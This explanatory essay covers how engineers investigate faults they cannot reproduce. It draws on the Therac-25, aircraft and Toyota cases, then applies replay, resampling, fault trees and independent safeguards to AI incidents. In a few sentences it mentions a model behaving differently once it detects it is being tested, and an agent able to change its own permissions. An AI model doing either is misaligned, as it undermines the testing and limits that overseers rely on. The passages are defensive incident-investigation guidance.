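| How often the fault appears | Chance that 500 re-tests all pass | Re-tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
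|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | Practically zero | 29 |
| 1 run in 100 | 0.7% | 299 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 61% | 2,995 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

If engineers think a fault that appears in one run out of 10,000 is equally likely to be still there or gone, 500 clean re-tests should lower their estimate that it is still there from 50 to 49 percent. For a fault that appears in one run out of 100, the same re-tests would lower the estimate to below 1 percent. Re-testing is a good way to rule out frequent faults, but it gives very little evidence about whether rare ones remain. Sixty runs of the yard's duplicate system would have had a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault only if it appeared at least once in about 20 runs.

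Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on every re-test having a reasonable chance of revealing the fault. A test detects the fault only if the right conditions are present, the fault appears under them, and the tester recognises it. If the conditions are present in one test out of 50, the fault then appears half the time, and the tester recognises it nine times out of ten, a single test has a detection probability of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.9 percent. If engineers learn how to create the conditions every time, that probability rises to 45 percent. Five tests that detect no fault then provide about as much evidence as 330 of the earlier ones.

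More tests don't help if the conditions that trigger the fault are never present. If an old lookup caused the yard incident, the duplicate system could have passed any number of tests, because its register already listed the closure.

### The accident that the maker could not reproduce

The best-documented example of this problem is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built to treat cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Eleven of the machines were in use in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

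A turntable inside the Therac-25 moves different equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, because much of the energy is lost in the equipment that shapes the X-rays. The patient is in great danger if the machine produces the strong beam while the turntable is in the wrong position. Earlier machines had separate hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software.

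On 26 July 1985, a 40-year-old woman came to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, for her 24th treatment. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did after the machine's frequent interruptions, and it stopped again. After the fifth stop, the machine suspended the treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day without incident. But the woman had felt a burning sensation, and three days later she had pain and severe swelling. An AECL technician later estimated that she had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, when a typical single dose is about 200. She died of her cancer that November. The autopsy found that if she had lived, she would have needed a total hip replacement because of the radiation.

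AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. Its engineers suspected that one of the small switches that report the turntable's position had failed briefly. They wired in that error and found that a single wrong signal could give the computer an ambiguous position. They also found a weakness in the mechanism that locks the turntable. AECL corrected both defects, but the experiment showed only that a bad switch could have caused the accident, and tests of the switch itself were inconclusive.

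AECL nevertheless told hospitals that the changes had made the system safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, but wrote in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". These statements can't both be right. If engineers are 80 percent sure they have found the cause, there is a 20 percent chance that the repair leaves the original danger untouched, so on average it cannot reduce the risk by more than a factor of five. To claim a factor of 100,000, they would have to be at least 99.999 percent sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think that a software error was probably responsible.

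The claim also made the next overdose harder to recognise. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, received the modifications in September 1985. In December a patient there developed a striped red burn on her hip. The staff considered whether the slotted trays that block part of the beam had caused it, but someone had already thrown away the ones used for her treatment. They also X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. When they wrote to AECL, the company replied that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later explained that nobody had believed it was an overdose after such a large improvement in safety.

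*The Therac-25 Incidents* counts this readiness to accept the switch as the cause, without adequate evidence, among the serious mistakes behind the accidents.

### Four days back in service at Tyler

The East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator was preparing a man for electron treatment. She typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor up to change the "x" to "e", and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The machine displayed "beam ready". When she started the beam, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54", and showed that it had delivered much less than the prescribed dose. She pressed the key to proceed, and the same thing happened again.

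The man had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get off the table when the second pulse hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The hospital's physicist found the machine's calibration within specification, and the centre used it for the rest of the day. Later simulations suggested that the man had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months after the incident.

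The centre took the machine out of service the next day. Two AECL engineers spent a day testing it but could not produce Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and the engineers suggested that an electrical problem had given the man a shock. An independent engineering firm checked this and found no grounding problem. The physicist checked the calibration again. The centre returned the machine to service on 7 April, after it had passed every test.

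On 11 April the same operator made the same typing mistake and corrected it the same way. Malfunction 54 appeared. The patient moaned for help, and he died on 1 May.

This time the physicist, Fritz Hager, took over the investigation. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and the two of them repeated it until the error message appeared. Leveson and Turner report that typing speed was the key factor. Hager needed practice before he could edit the prescription fast enough to produce the error at will. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce it. Hager explained that the data had to be entered quickly, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

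The fault was in how the program shared information between tasks. One task set the turntable and another set the strength of the beam, and they could read the operator's entry at different times. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds, and the program could miss a correction that the operator finished during that time. The turntable then moved to the position for electrons while the beam kept its settings for X-rays. A skilled operator could type fast enough to trigger this in routine work, but a cautious tester who typed slowly would never see it.

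Hager's reproduction was much stronger evidence than AECL's experiment with the switch. He started from what the operator had done, got the same message, and found a dose large enough to explain the injuries. AECL had shown that a suspected cause could produce a fault.

The University of Chicago used an older model, the Therac-20, to teach students. Its fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week and then gave no trouble for months. Frank Borger, a physicist there, noticed that they tripped whenever a new class started. New students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, so they exposed the fault more often than people who knew how to use the machine properly. Borger found that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. The same software error was responsible, but the Therac-20's separate protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on.

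Confirming one cause did not make the Therac-25 safe. In January 1987, nine months after Hager's experiments, another patient at Yakima received an overdose.

### When the workshop finds nothing

Aircraft maintenance has the same problem on a much larger scale. A crew reports a malfunction, a technician replaces an electronic unit, and the workshop finds that the unit works. Engineers usually call this "no fault found". *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) says that most avionics engineers agree on a rate of 30 to 50 percent for any given system. That is closer to a shared estimate than to a measurement, and companies don't agree on what to count. In a survey of about 120 aerospace organisations, only 56 percent used the term "no fault found". Some British engineers would prefer "fault not found", because the usual term suggests that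 there was never a fault. A construction vehicle maker that had tried another name said it only confused people.

Some units sent to the workshop have no fault, so a high no-fault-found rate doesn't mean that the workshop misses half of all faults. Technicians who need to return an aircraft to service quickly may replace three units because that takes less time than finding the faulty one. The workshop will then correctly find nothing wrong with two of them. In other cases the original report was mistaken, or the fault is in wiring that stayed on the aircraft.

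But some of the units really are faulty. Khan and colleagues list poor solder joints, loose connections and damaged circuit boards among the common causes, and note that some faults appear only under particular operating conditions. A connection that opens when the aircraft vibrates may stay closed on a bench. Even when the bench reproduces the right conditions, a test can miss a brief fault. If a connection opens for one second in every hour, a ten-minute test that monitors it continuously has about a 1 in 6 chance of catching the fault. If the test equipment instead divides the ten minutes equally among 100 connections, it monitors the faulty one for only six seconds, and the chance falls to about 1 in 500.

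A unit that passes usually goes back into stock labelled serviceable. Khan and colleagues estimate the cost with a hypothetical fleet that flies 30,000 hours a year and has one type of unit that fails every 300 hours. The fleet returns 100 units a year at £10,000 each. If the workshop finds no fault in half of them, the operator spends £500,000 a year without repairing anything. Suppose ten of those 50 units have an intermittent fault. All ten go back into aircraft, and if each fails once more, the operator pays another £100,000. The more serious problem may be that a crew now depends on a unit that has already failed and has not been repaired.

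The unit's history can be more informative than another bench test. Suppose one in five units that pass the test is faulty. A faulty unit has an 80 percent chance of coming back with the same complaint within a few months, and a healthy one has a 5 percent chance. If a unit comes back, the probability that it is faulty rises from 20 to 80 percent, even if it passes the bench test again. But the workshop can use this evidence only if it records the complaint under the unit's serial number. An AI operator can similarly keep a record of every unexplained incident, including the versions and settings in use, so that it can compare the next incident with it.

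### A window of one millisecond

On 8 September 2026, a software defect disrupted air traffic across the United Kingdom. The preliminary report by NATS (2026), the country's main air traffic control provider, describes the defect as old and previously unknown. The failure required very specific events to coincide. NATS handled 6,094 flights that day instead of about 8,000.

The flight data system had begun to process a manual request for an aircraft's identification code when a message with higher priority arrived. It paused the request, dealt with the message, and then failed to resume the request correctly, which corrupted data that it used in later updates. The sequence took about a millisecond. According to the report, as quoted in the Cyprus Mail, the update would have completed normally if the message had arrived one millisecond earlier or later.

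According to Formosa Deportiva's *Flight chaos for hundreds of thousands was caused in millisecond by software*, the error first occurred at 10:00, and engineers learned two minutes later that the link to the London control centre had dropped. At 10:06 they reported that the system seemed to have recovered with no effect on operations. The link dropped again at 12:32, and the system failed completely an hour later. The engineers were right to have kept investigating after the recovery, because two and a half hours of normal operation provided almost no evidence about whether the fault would return.

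The transport secretary asked why nobody had found the defect earlier. Ordinary testing would have been unlikely to find it. Suppose the dangerous moment lasts one millisecond and a message with higher priority arrives about once a second. One request in 1,000 would then be interrupted at that moment, and testers would need about 3,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure. The real combination was probably much rarer. Once engineers know the sequence, however, they can pause a request and insert the message at the right point. If the old software then fails every time and the new software never does, a handful of tests is stronger evidence that the fix works than years of normal service. The supplier has delivered a permanent fix, which NATS is testing. The aviation regulator's own review is due to produce an initial report by the end of January 2027, according to CAPA's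 *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026*.

NATS's 2023 failure was easier to reproduce. One flight plan containing two separate waypoints with the same name stopped both the main system and its backup. The backup had in effect re-tested the fault immediately, with the same input and result. In 2026, the same request and message would have done no harm at a slightly different time. Investigators reproducing a timing fault therefore need a record of when each event happened as well as what it contained.

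### Replaying an AI incident

If the operator saved the right information, engineers can rerun the software from the moment before the failure as often as they like. This is a major advantage over investigating a radiation machine or an aircraft.

Engineers should start by replaying everything that reached the model, including the standing instructions, earlier messages, the driver's request and the register's reply. They have to use the same weights and sampling settings, and they should supply the tools' replies from the log. A live lookup would return today's list of closures, and a live radio function might send a real driver the wrong instruction.

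Because the model's replies vary, engineers resample, which means that they return to the same saved point and let the model continue many times. This tells them how often the failure follows from that point. They then change one element and resample again. In the yard, the results might look like this:

| Change to the saved run | Replays that choose track 7, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 962 |
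| Register reply that lists track 7 as closed | 0 |
| Earlier messages removed | 958 |
| Last month's standing instructions | 965 |
| A different server | 960 |

These invented results would point clearly to the register's reply. The other differences are no larger than chance would produce. The result would be much harder to interpret if the unchanged run chose track 7 in only three of 1,000 replays. Getting 1,000 clean replays after a change would then prove little, because it would happen about one time in 20 even if the change had no effect. The engineers would need several thousand replays for each change, which might take a few hours of computing but would be far less disruptive than another month of closures in the yard.

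Whether engineers start from a failing run or a healthy one affects which causes they find. Suppose the failure needs two conditions together, such as an old lookup and a driver's message that mentions track 7 by name. If the engineers start from the failing run, removing either condition stops the failure, so they will find both. If they start from a healthy run and add one condition at a time, neither causes a failure, and they may wrongly clear both. But when either of two conditions is enough to cause the failure, removing only one from the failing run changes nothing, so engineers have to try removing pairs. Ten suspected conditions make 45 pairs, which are tedious to test by hand but easy for a program.

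Many AI systems are agents, which use tools to carry out a task in a series of steps. The run often goes wrong at an earlier step than the one where the failure becomes visible. Engineers can give the log to another language model and ask it to find the mistake, but its answer only suggests where to look, and a replay is needed to confirm it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on logs from systems in which several agents work together. The methods were much better at naming the agent responsible than at finding the decisive step, and even the best method missed the step in most cases.

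Resampling can test such a suggestion directly. Suppose an agent took 12 steps and then deleted the wrong file. Engineers continue the run 200 times from each saved step. If the file is deleted in 4 percent of the continuations from just before step 7 and 70 percent of those from just after it, most of the increase in risk came from step 7. The engineers can conclude this without trusting the explanation the agent wrote at the time.

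This method is limited because a replay can depart from the recorded path. If the agent queries the register about track 5 this time, the log has no reply to return. The engineers then have to stop, invent a reply, or use a simulator. An invented or simulated reply tests the engineers' own assumptions along with the agent. A model may also behave differently if it detects from a simulated reply that it is being tested.

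### What a missing record costs

Missing records repeatedly limited the Therac-25 investigations. At the clinic in Marietta, Georgia, where the first overdose occurred, the feature that printed each prescription was switched off, so there was no paper record of the treatment. At Yakima, the trays were gone. At Tyler, the operator remembered what the machine had not recorded, but an AI system may work for hours with nobody watching.

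Engineers who don't have the full text that reached the model have to rebuild the input from templates and assume that nothing was different that afternoon. They also need the tools' replies to tell whether the model misread a correct reply or followed a wrong one. In the yard, the first fault would require a repair to the model and the second a repair to the register connection. Without timestamps in the log, engineers cannot tell that a lookup was eight minutes old.

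If the exact model version is no longer available, investigators may be unable to replay the incident. An operator that rents its model can send the saved text to the supplier's newer version, but a safe reply is very little evidence about the old one. It might even be misleading, because a manager who sees 1,000 safe replies may conclude that the incident was a fluke. An operator that expects to investigate incidents should therefore agree with its supplier on how long each version will stay available after a serious failure. The logs contain personal and commercial information, so operators can rarely keep all of them forever. A reasonable compromise is to save everything for a few weeks and keep the records around any incident for much longer.

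### Running an odd result again

AI developers also re-test when a result looks wrong. Suppose a model scores 71 percent on a set of 500 problems one week and 64 percent the next, with no known change. Someone runs the set again, gets 71 percent, and clears the model for release. If the first two runs had used different problems, chance would produce a gap that large in only about 2 of 100 comparisons, and it should do so even less often on the same problems. The third score does not rule out a fault, because a serving fault that affects one run in three could easily produce these results.

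*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a check that could catch this habit. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without an AI assistant's help. The topics would include any failures or anomalies in the results and what the team did about them. A team that failed the audit would have to pause any release that depended on the work. The paper proposes a pilot and acknowledges that there is no real-world experience with these audits, so a case like the one above can only illustrate how they might work.

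The proposed standard does not require researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field understands. At least one person has to show "due consideration" in analysing the results. A team that had compared the model versions, checked the scoring program and tested each server could therefore pass even if it never explained the 64 percent. It would be harder to pass after only rerunning the test.

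Understanding also affects who can reproduce a fault. Khan and colleagues describe research comparing technicians trained on procedures with technicians trained on how the system works. Both groups did equally well on familiar faults, but those who understood the system did better on new ones. AI developers may be losing some of this understanding as models write more of their code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who said that "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". In their analysis of open-source AI projects, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026. That is only indirect evidence, since a short comment can reflect a careful reading.

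The audits depend on the same arithmetic as any other re-test. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, a random sample of 17 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 5 percent would fail, the auditors need to sample 90 for the same chance, and they would do better to start with the projects where someone repeated a test after a bad result and recorded only the good one.

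## Design analysis and added protection when the fault stays hidden

When re-tests do not reproduce a failure, engineers can still study the design, list the possible causes, rule out those the evidence contradicts, and protect the system against the rest. Boeing's 787 returned to service on this basis in 2013 after two battery failures that nobody could fully explain. The method can fail if the list is incomplete or if the protection shares a weakness with the system it protects.

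### How a fault tree narrows the search

Engineers build a fault tree by working backwards from the failure. Under each event, they write the events that could have caused it, joined by an OR gate if any one is enough or an AND gate if all of them have to happen together. They repeat this until they reach events they can check. Part of the yard's tree might look like this, with every line under a single OR gate.

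| Possible cause | Evidence that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| The clerk had not entered the closure | The register's log shows the entry at 14:02 |
| The system used an old lookup | A record that it made a fresh lookup at 14:06 |
| The model received the closure and chose track 7 anyway | The text that reached the model does not list the closure |
| The radio function changed the track number | The driver's message matches the model's output |

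Evidence rules out a cause only if that cause would have left a trace and the trace is missing. The yard's log looks the same for old and fresh lookups, so a normal log is not evidence against the second line.

Ruling out causes also makes it more likely that the true cause is missing from the list. Suppose engineers list five causes, give each an 18 percent chance of being the right one, and leave 10 percent for something they have not thought of. If they rule out four, the chance of an unlisted cause rises to 36 percent (10 of the remaining 28). A team that concludes the fifth cause must be the right one ignores that chance.

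### Toyota's electronic throttle

Toyota replaced the mechanical link between pedal and throttle in its 2002 Camry with sensors, a motor and software. Drivers of several Toyota models later reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves. The company recalled cars over loose floor mats and sticking pedals, but these problems did not explain every report. The US road safety regulator (NHTSA) asked NASA to look for an electronic cause.

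NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) began with drivers' complaints, including 831 about Camrys. More than half of the reported events involved a wide throttle opening with no known cause. Complaints rose after news coverage but did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. Engineers could not reproduce the failure on demand in any car. The affected cars had different pedals, throttles and computers, so the engineers had no single production process to examine and analyzed the design instead.

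The NASA team assumed that a flaw existed and tried to find it. They grouped the possible causes by function in a fishbone diagram with nine main areas, such as the pedal, the cruise control and the idle speed control, then checked each cause by analysis or test. They exposed six cars bought from complainants to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, while certification typically requires about 30. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up. In one test, engineers did open a throttle by feeding a strong signal directly into both pedal sensor wires, which would not happen in normal driving.

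Software specialists searched more than 280,000 lines of code with several automatic tools and built models of the throttle functions. They did not find a defect that could cause the acceleration by itself. Two possibilities remained:

- two electrical faults in the pedal sensors that together imitate a driver pressing the pedal
- a malfunction in the main processor that opens the throttle without alerting the monitoring system.

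Engineers found the first fault in a pedal from a complainant's car. A tin whisker, a thin metal crystal that can grow from a tin surface and conduct electricity, had partly connected the two sensor outputs. If such a connection formed while the car was moving, the car displayed a warning and limited the throttle. After a restart, however, pressing the pedal slowly produced a jumpy response, and the throttle could open fully without the limit engaging. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle. A runaway throttle would have required a second fault of a specific kind.

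An undetected first fault makes a dangerous pair of faults much more likely. If each of two independent faults has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in any hour, the chance that both occur in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if the first fault typically stays unnoticed for 1,000 hours, about 1 percent of cars have it at any time, and the hourly chance of the dangerous pair rises to about 1 in 10 million, 1,000 times higher.

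The team considered this explanation unlikely because the first fault should usually have triggered diagnostic codes, and warranty records showed no unusual number of them. This reasoning is sound for faults that trigger a code, but it is weaker for the newer pedals, because the team found that some first faults in them might not trigger one.

### Why finding no proof did not clear the throttle

NASA's engineers wrote that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". They thought no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove that such complex electronics and software had no errors. They also could not observe the signals inside the engine computer, and they did not study faults in timing margins. No car recorded what its software was doing before an event.

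Toyota's road tests do little to change this. The company reported driving 35 million test miles between 2005 and 2010, while drivers reported unintended acceleration about once every 1.4 billion miles. If the events happened only as often as drivers reported them, Toyota had about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing one in its tests.

The public announcement was less careful than the report. In a statement from the U.S. Department of Transportation, a NASA engineer said there was no evidence that electronics had caused large unintended accelerations, which matches the report. But although the investigation had only failed to find an electronic cause, the transport secretary said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

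Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, disputes some of the facts behind NASA's study. He testified for the plaintiffs in lawsuits against Toyota and had not seen the source code himself, though others on his side had. He points out that NASA analysed the main processor's software but not the monitoring chip's. NASA also believed that the 2005 Camry's memory had error correction, but according to trial testimony it did not. If so, some of the memory faults that NASA discounted are possible causes again. Investigators can limit this problem by recording which facts they used to rule out each cause, so that they know which causes to reconsider if a fact is wrong.

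He mainly criticizes the design. According to evidence at the trial, one software task, known publicly as "Task X", both calculated the throttle angle and ran most of the safety checks. If it stopped, most of the checks stopped too, and the throttle could stay open. A watchdog timer, which resets a stalled computer, did not detect when this task stopped. A separate check on the monitoring chip acted only when the brake pedal's state changed, so a driver who was already braking would have had to release the pedal completely to trigger it.

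In 2013 an Oklahoma jury accepted that the throttle system had caused a fatal crash and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages and still denied that the system was defective. The verdict is weak evidence about the cause, because a civil jury decides what is more likely than not and nobody could show that the task had stopped in that car. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) rejected a request to investigate low-speed surging in Corollas, and its 2016 notice of the same title rejected a request to make Toyota correct its throttle software.

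Koopman's argument about the design holds even if Task X had nothing to do with that crash. Random faults in chips are rare but happen somewhere in a large fleet. He roughly estimates 31 dangerous faults a year per chip for a single year's production of Camrys, though the safety checks would catch some of them. A manufacturer that cannot prevent all such faults needs a "fault containment region", a boundary that a fault cannot cross, with the safety check on the other side.

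NASA similarly concluded that letting the brake override the throttle protects the driver whether the fault is electronic, mechanical or in the software. The override can work without a diagnosis, but it must be independent of the throttle control. Koopman reports that the 2010 Camry ran its brake override inside Task X, where a single failure could disable both.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 on its way from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but the movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

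The aircraft had three units that supplied flight data, including the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigator, one unit began to send brief false values, or spikes. The flight computers normally averaged the angles from the first two units. If one of these differed greatly from the others, the computers reused an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for almost any single error, but a second spike could get through if it arrived 1.2 seconds after the first.

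The investigators understood how the spikes moved the aircraft, but not what had caused them. The unit had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another, so that an altitude, for instance, might be labelled as an angle. They considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electrical interference, and judged each unlikely. Australian Aviation reported that they had flown around a naval transmitter near the accident site to see whether its signals could produce the spikes. The last possible cause was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip, but they had too little evidence to confirm it or rule it out.

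The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006. It worked normally after someone switched it off and on, and it was on the aircraft again in 2008. That December, a different unit failed on another of the airline's A330s. Neither failure caused a pitch-down. ATSB knew of only these three failures in more than 128 million hours of unit operation, and only one resulting pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Because one unit had failed twice, a rare trigger acting on a few unusually susceptible units was more plausible than chance alone. But nobody could identify the other susceptible units, so worst-case change-out was not practical.

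Airbus first gave crews a procedure for handling a failing unit and then redesigned how the flight computers process angle of attack. The unit's manufacturer also improved its self-test. The ATSB concluded that passengers could be confident that "the same type of accident will not reoccur", although the trigger was still unknown.

That is a strong claim, but it covers only the part of the chain of events that the investigators understood. Engineers can feed false angles into the new software at any interval they choose and see whether it commands a pitch-down, without knowing what makes a real unit produce them. But they cannot rule out that a unit will send spikes again, or that a different kind of bad data will cause a different accident.

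The accident also shows that conforming to a design does little to prove the design is adequate. The data unit met its specifications for reliability and undetected failures, and the weakness in the flight computers was within the probability that certification rules allow for a hazardous event. Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues (2020) note in *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* that in accidents of this type, the equipment that receives the bad data typically works as its designers intended. The problem is a missing requirement, in this case for an adequate check that the incoming angles were reasonable, so comparing the flight computers with their accepted design would have found nothing wrong.

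### The Boeing 787 batteries

On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 overheated in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the American 787s, and authorities elsewhere grounded the rest.

In both aircraft, cells in an eight-cell battery had gone into thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reactions that produce it, and the heat had spread from cell to cell. Before certification, Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had two such events in fewer than 100,000 flight hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two events that early would have been at most about 1 in 20,000.

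Investigators did not know what had started the overheating, so Boeing addressed the possible causes as a group. To make a failure less likely and less able to spread, it added insulation between the cells, narrowed the range of charging voltages, and changed how its supplier made and tested the batteries. It also put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure, with a tube to carry gas out of the aircraft, to contain any failure that still occurred.

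Boeing provoked battery failures in ground tests to check that the enclosure contained them, and it made a demonstration flight on 5 April. The FAA approved the redesign two weeks later, and airlines resumed flights that month. The following January, one cell in a parked Japan Airlines 787 at Tokyo's Narita airport overheated and vented. The failure did not spread to the other cells. The redesign had limited the damage but had not prevented a cell from failing.

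The final reports appeared in late 2014. The NTSB attributed the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one cell, but could not establish for certain what had caused the short. It faulted Boeing for not designing against the most severe effects of such a short, and the FAA for not noticing this during certification. Japan's investigators did not find the origin of the Takamatsu failure either. They concluded that development tests had not properly reproduced how the battery was installed in the aircraft, so engineers had underestimated the effects of an internal short. Boeing had also relied on containment in its original safety argument, but had wrongly assumed that a shorted cell would release smoke without igniting neighbouring cells.

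Critics objected that airlines were flying again with the same basic battery and an unknown defect. They were right, and the enclosure solves only part of the problem. It protects the aircraft from the battery, but a destroyed battery no longer supplies power, so engineers also have to show that the aircraft can land safely without it. They also have to identify the worst case correctly for a test to represent it. In 2014 the NTSB asked the FAA to require a test that forces one cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as it would be in the aircraft and under the conditions that produce the most severe outcome.

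### From a removed fault to a limited effect

Added protection supports the claim that the fault's effects will stay within known limits even if the fault is still there, whereas a repair usually supports the claim that the fault is gone.

| Case | What stayed unknown | Protection | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Why throttles opened wide, if the reports were accurate | Brake overrides throttle | The override keeps working when the throttle software fails |
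| Qantas 72 | What triggered the spikes | Flight computers reject them | Engineers have considered the patterns that bad data can take |
| Boeing 787 | What started the internal short | Insulation, steel enclosure and vent | The fire is no worse than in the tests, and the aircraft can lose the battery |

The second claim is easier to test, because engineers can create the dangerous condition deliberately without knowing how it arises in service. In JPL's rating system, the claim could justify a 2 for a failure whose cause is unknown. Similarly, the Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam before anyone knew that its software had an error.

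The limit has to be enforced from outside the suspected part. An instruction telling the yard system's model never to use a closed track relies on the component that may have failed. The separate blocking program reads the register itself, so it can work even if the model follows none of its instructions.

### Listing the causes inside a learned model

A fault tree works well on the parts around the yard's model. Engineers can follow a closure from the clerk to the register, through the lookup and into the text the model received, and ask at each link whether the correct information arrived. Every possible cause falls under either "yes" or "no", so the branches include even causes nobody has thought of.

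The tree stops being useful at the line "the model received the closure and chose track 7 anyway". Engineers can suggest that the model confused two track numbers, gave too much weight to the driver's wording, or was trained on few similar cases. Two of these explanations might describe the same behaviour, and nobody can show that the list is complete.

So it is safer to assume that the model could send any instruction its connections allow. The engineers then need to know where each instruction could lead, which they can work out from the track plan, the radio function and the rules that drivers follow.

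### What interpretability can rule out

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, such as "track 7 is closed". They then strengthen, remove or replace a pattern to see whether the model's reply changes.

The yard's engineers could use this on a saved run that still fails. If the pattern for the closure is present and strengthening it makes the model choose another track, the model probably detected the closure but gave it too little weight, which helps narrow down why that run failed. If they find no such pattern, the result rules out very little, because the model may have missed the closure or may represent closures in a form they did not look for.

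Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the steps behind replies from one of the company's models and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Methods have developed since then, but a good explanation of one reply would still not rule out other requests leading to the same mistake. As of 2026, interpretability can support or contradict a suspected cause, but it cannot certify that a large model has no remaining way to produce a dangerous output.

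### What formal verification can rule out

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every permitted input. Suppose a small network calculates 2x − y, where x and y are between 0 and 1. The result is largest when x = 1 and y = 0, which proves, without testing any inputs, that it can never exceed 2.

Most neural networks are much harder to check because each internal unit can switch between two ways of behaving. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations, although a good checking program can rule out most of them in groups. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks of about this size. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and no one appears to have proved a comparable safety property for a full-size model. Even for a precise rule, such as the one about closed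 tracks, a proof about the model alone would have to cover every way a driver could word a request.

The blocking program is much better suited to design analysis because it is small, conventional software with an exact requirement. Engineers can use a model checker, a tool that explores every order in which events could occur. People cannot reliably do this by hand, because the steps of two programs running together can occur in 20 different orders if each program has three steps, and in 184,756 if each has ten. NASA used a model checker called Spin on Toyota's code.

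In the yard, a model checker would find that the blocking program can read the register while track 7 is open, then release the instruction just after the clerk enters a closure. The wagons would then be on their way to a closed track. Ordinary tests would rarely produce this timing. One remedy is for the program to reserve the track before it releases the instruction, and for the register to refuse a closure until the movement is finished. The work crew would wait for the register to confirm the closure before stepping onto the track. The engineers can find and fix this weakness without knowing what happened at 14:06.

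The proof covers only what the engineers put into their model. If they assume that the clerk always enters the right track number, the proof does not protect against a clerk who types 1 instead of 7. The program also has to stay simple enough to analyze. According to Koopman, features of Toyota's code made a full analysis of its worst-case timing too difficult for NASA.

### When an outside limit can replace a diagnosis

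An operator can restart without a diagnosis if every route to the serious harm passes through a point where an independent safeguard can stop it. The yard nearly meets this condition, because the AI system can move wagons only by sending a message that names a track. The blocking program can check every message, and blocking one leaves the wagons standing still, which is usually safe.

The argument is much weaker for a system that gives medical advice. The harm comes from what the text means, and recognising a dangerous answer may take as much judgement as writing a good one. Developers often use a second model as a filter, but the two models may make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model gives one dangerous answer in every 10,000 answers, and the filter misses 5 percent of the dangerous answers in its tests. If the two models fail independently, a dangerous answer gets through once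 in every 200,000 answers. If they tend to fail on the same answers, and the filter misses 80 percent of the first model's dangerous ones, the rate is one in 12,500, which is only slightly better than having no filter.

Limits on an agent's actions give only partial protection against an unidentified fault. An agent whose account has no permission to delete files cannot delete the wrong one, whatever went wrong in its reasoning, provided that it cannot change its own permissions. A spending limit of £500 a day caps direct losses in the same way. Neither limit prevents the agent from writing faulty code that a person later installs with full permissions. An operator has to look for such indirect routes before treating the limit as a substitute for finding the cause.

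Kroll and colleagues judge safety by the whole system. They are sceptical of filters and guardrails and would rather remove the hazard from the design. The yard can do this by having the work crew lock the points before anyone steps onto track 7, so that wagons cannot enter it. This protects the crew even if the model is wrong, a lookup is old or a clerk forgets something. The only new requirement is that someone fits the lock.

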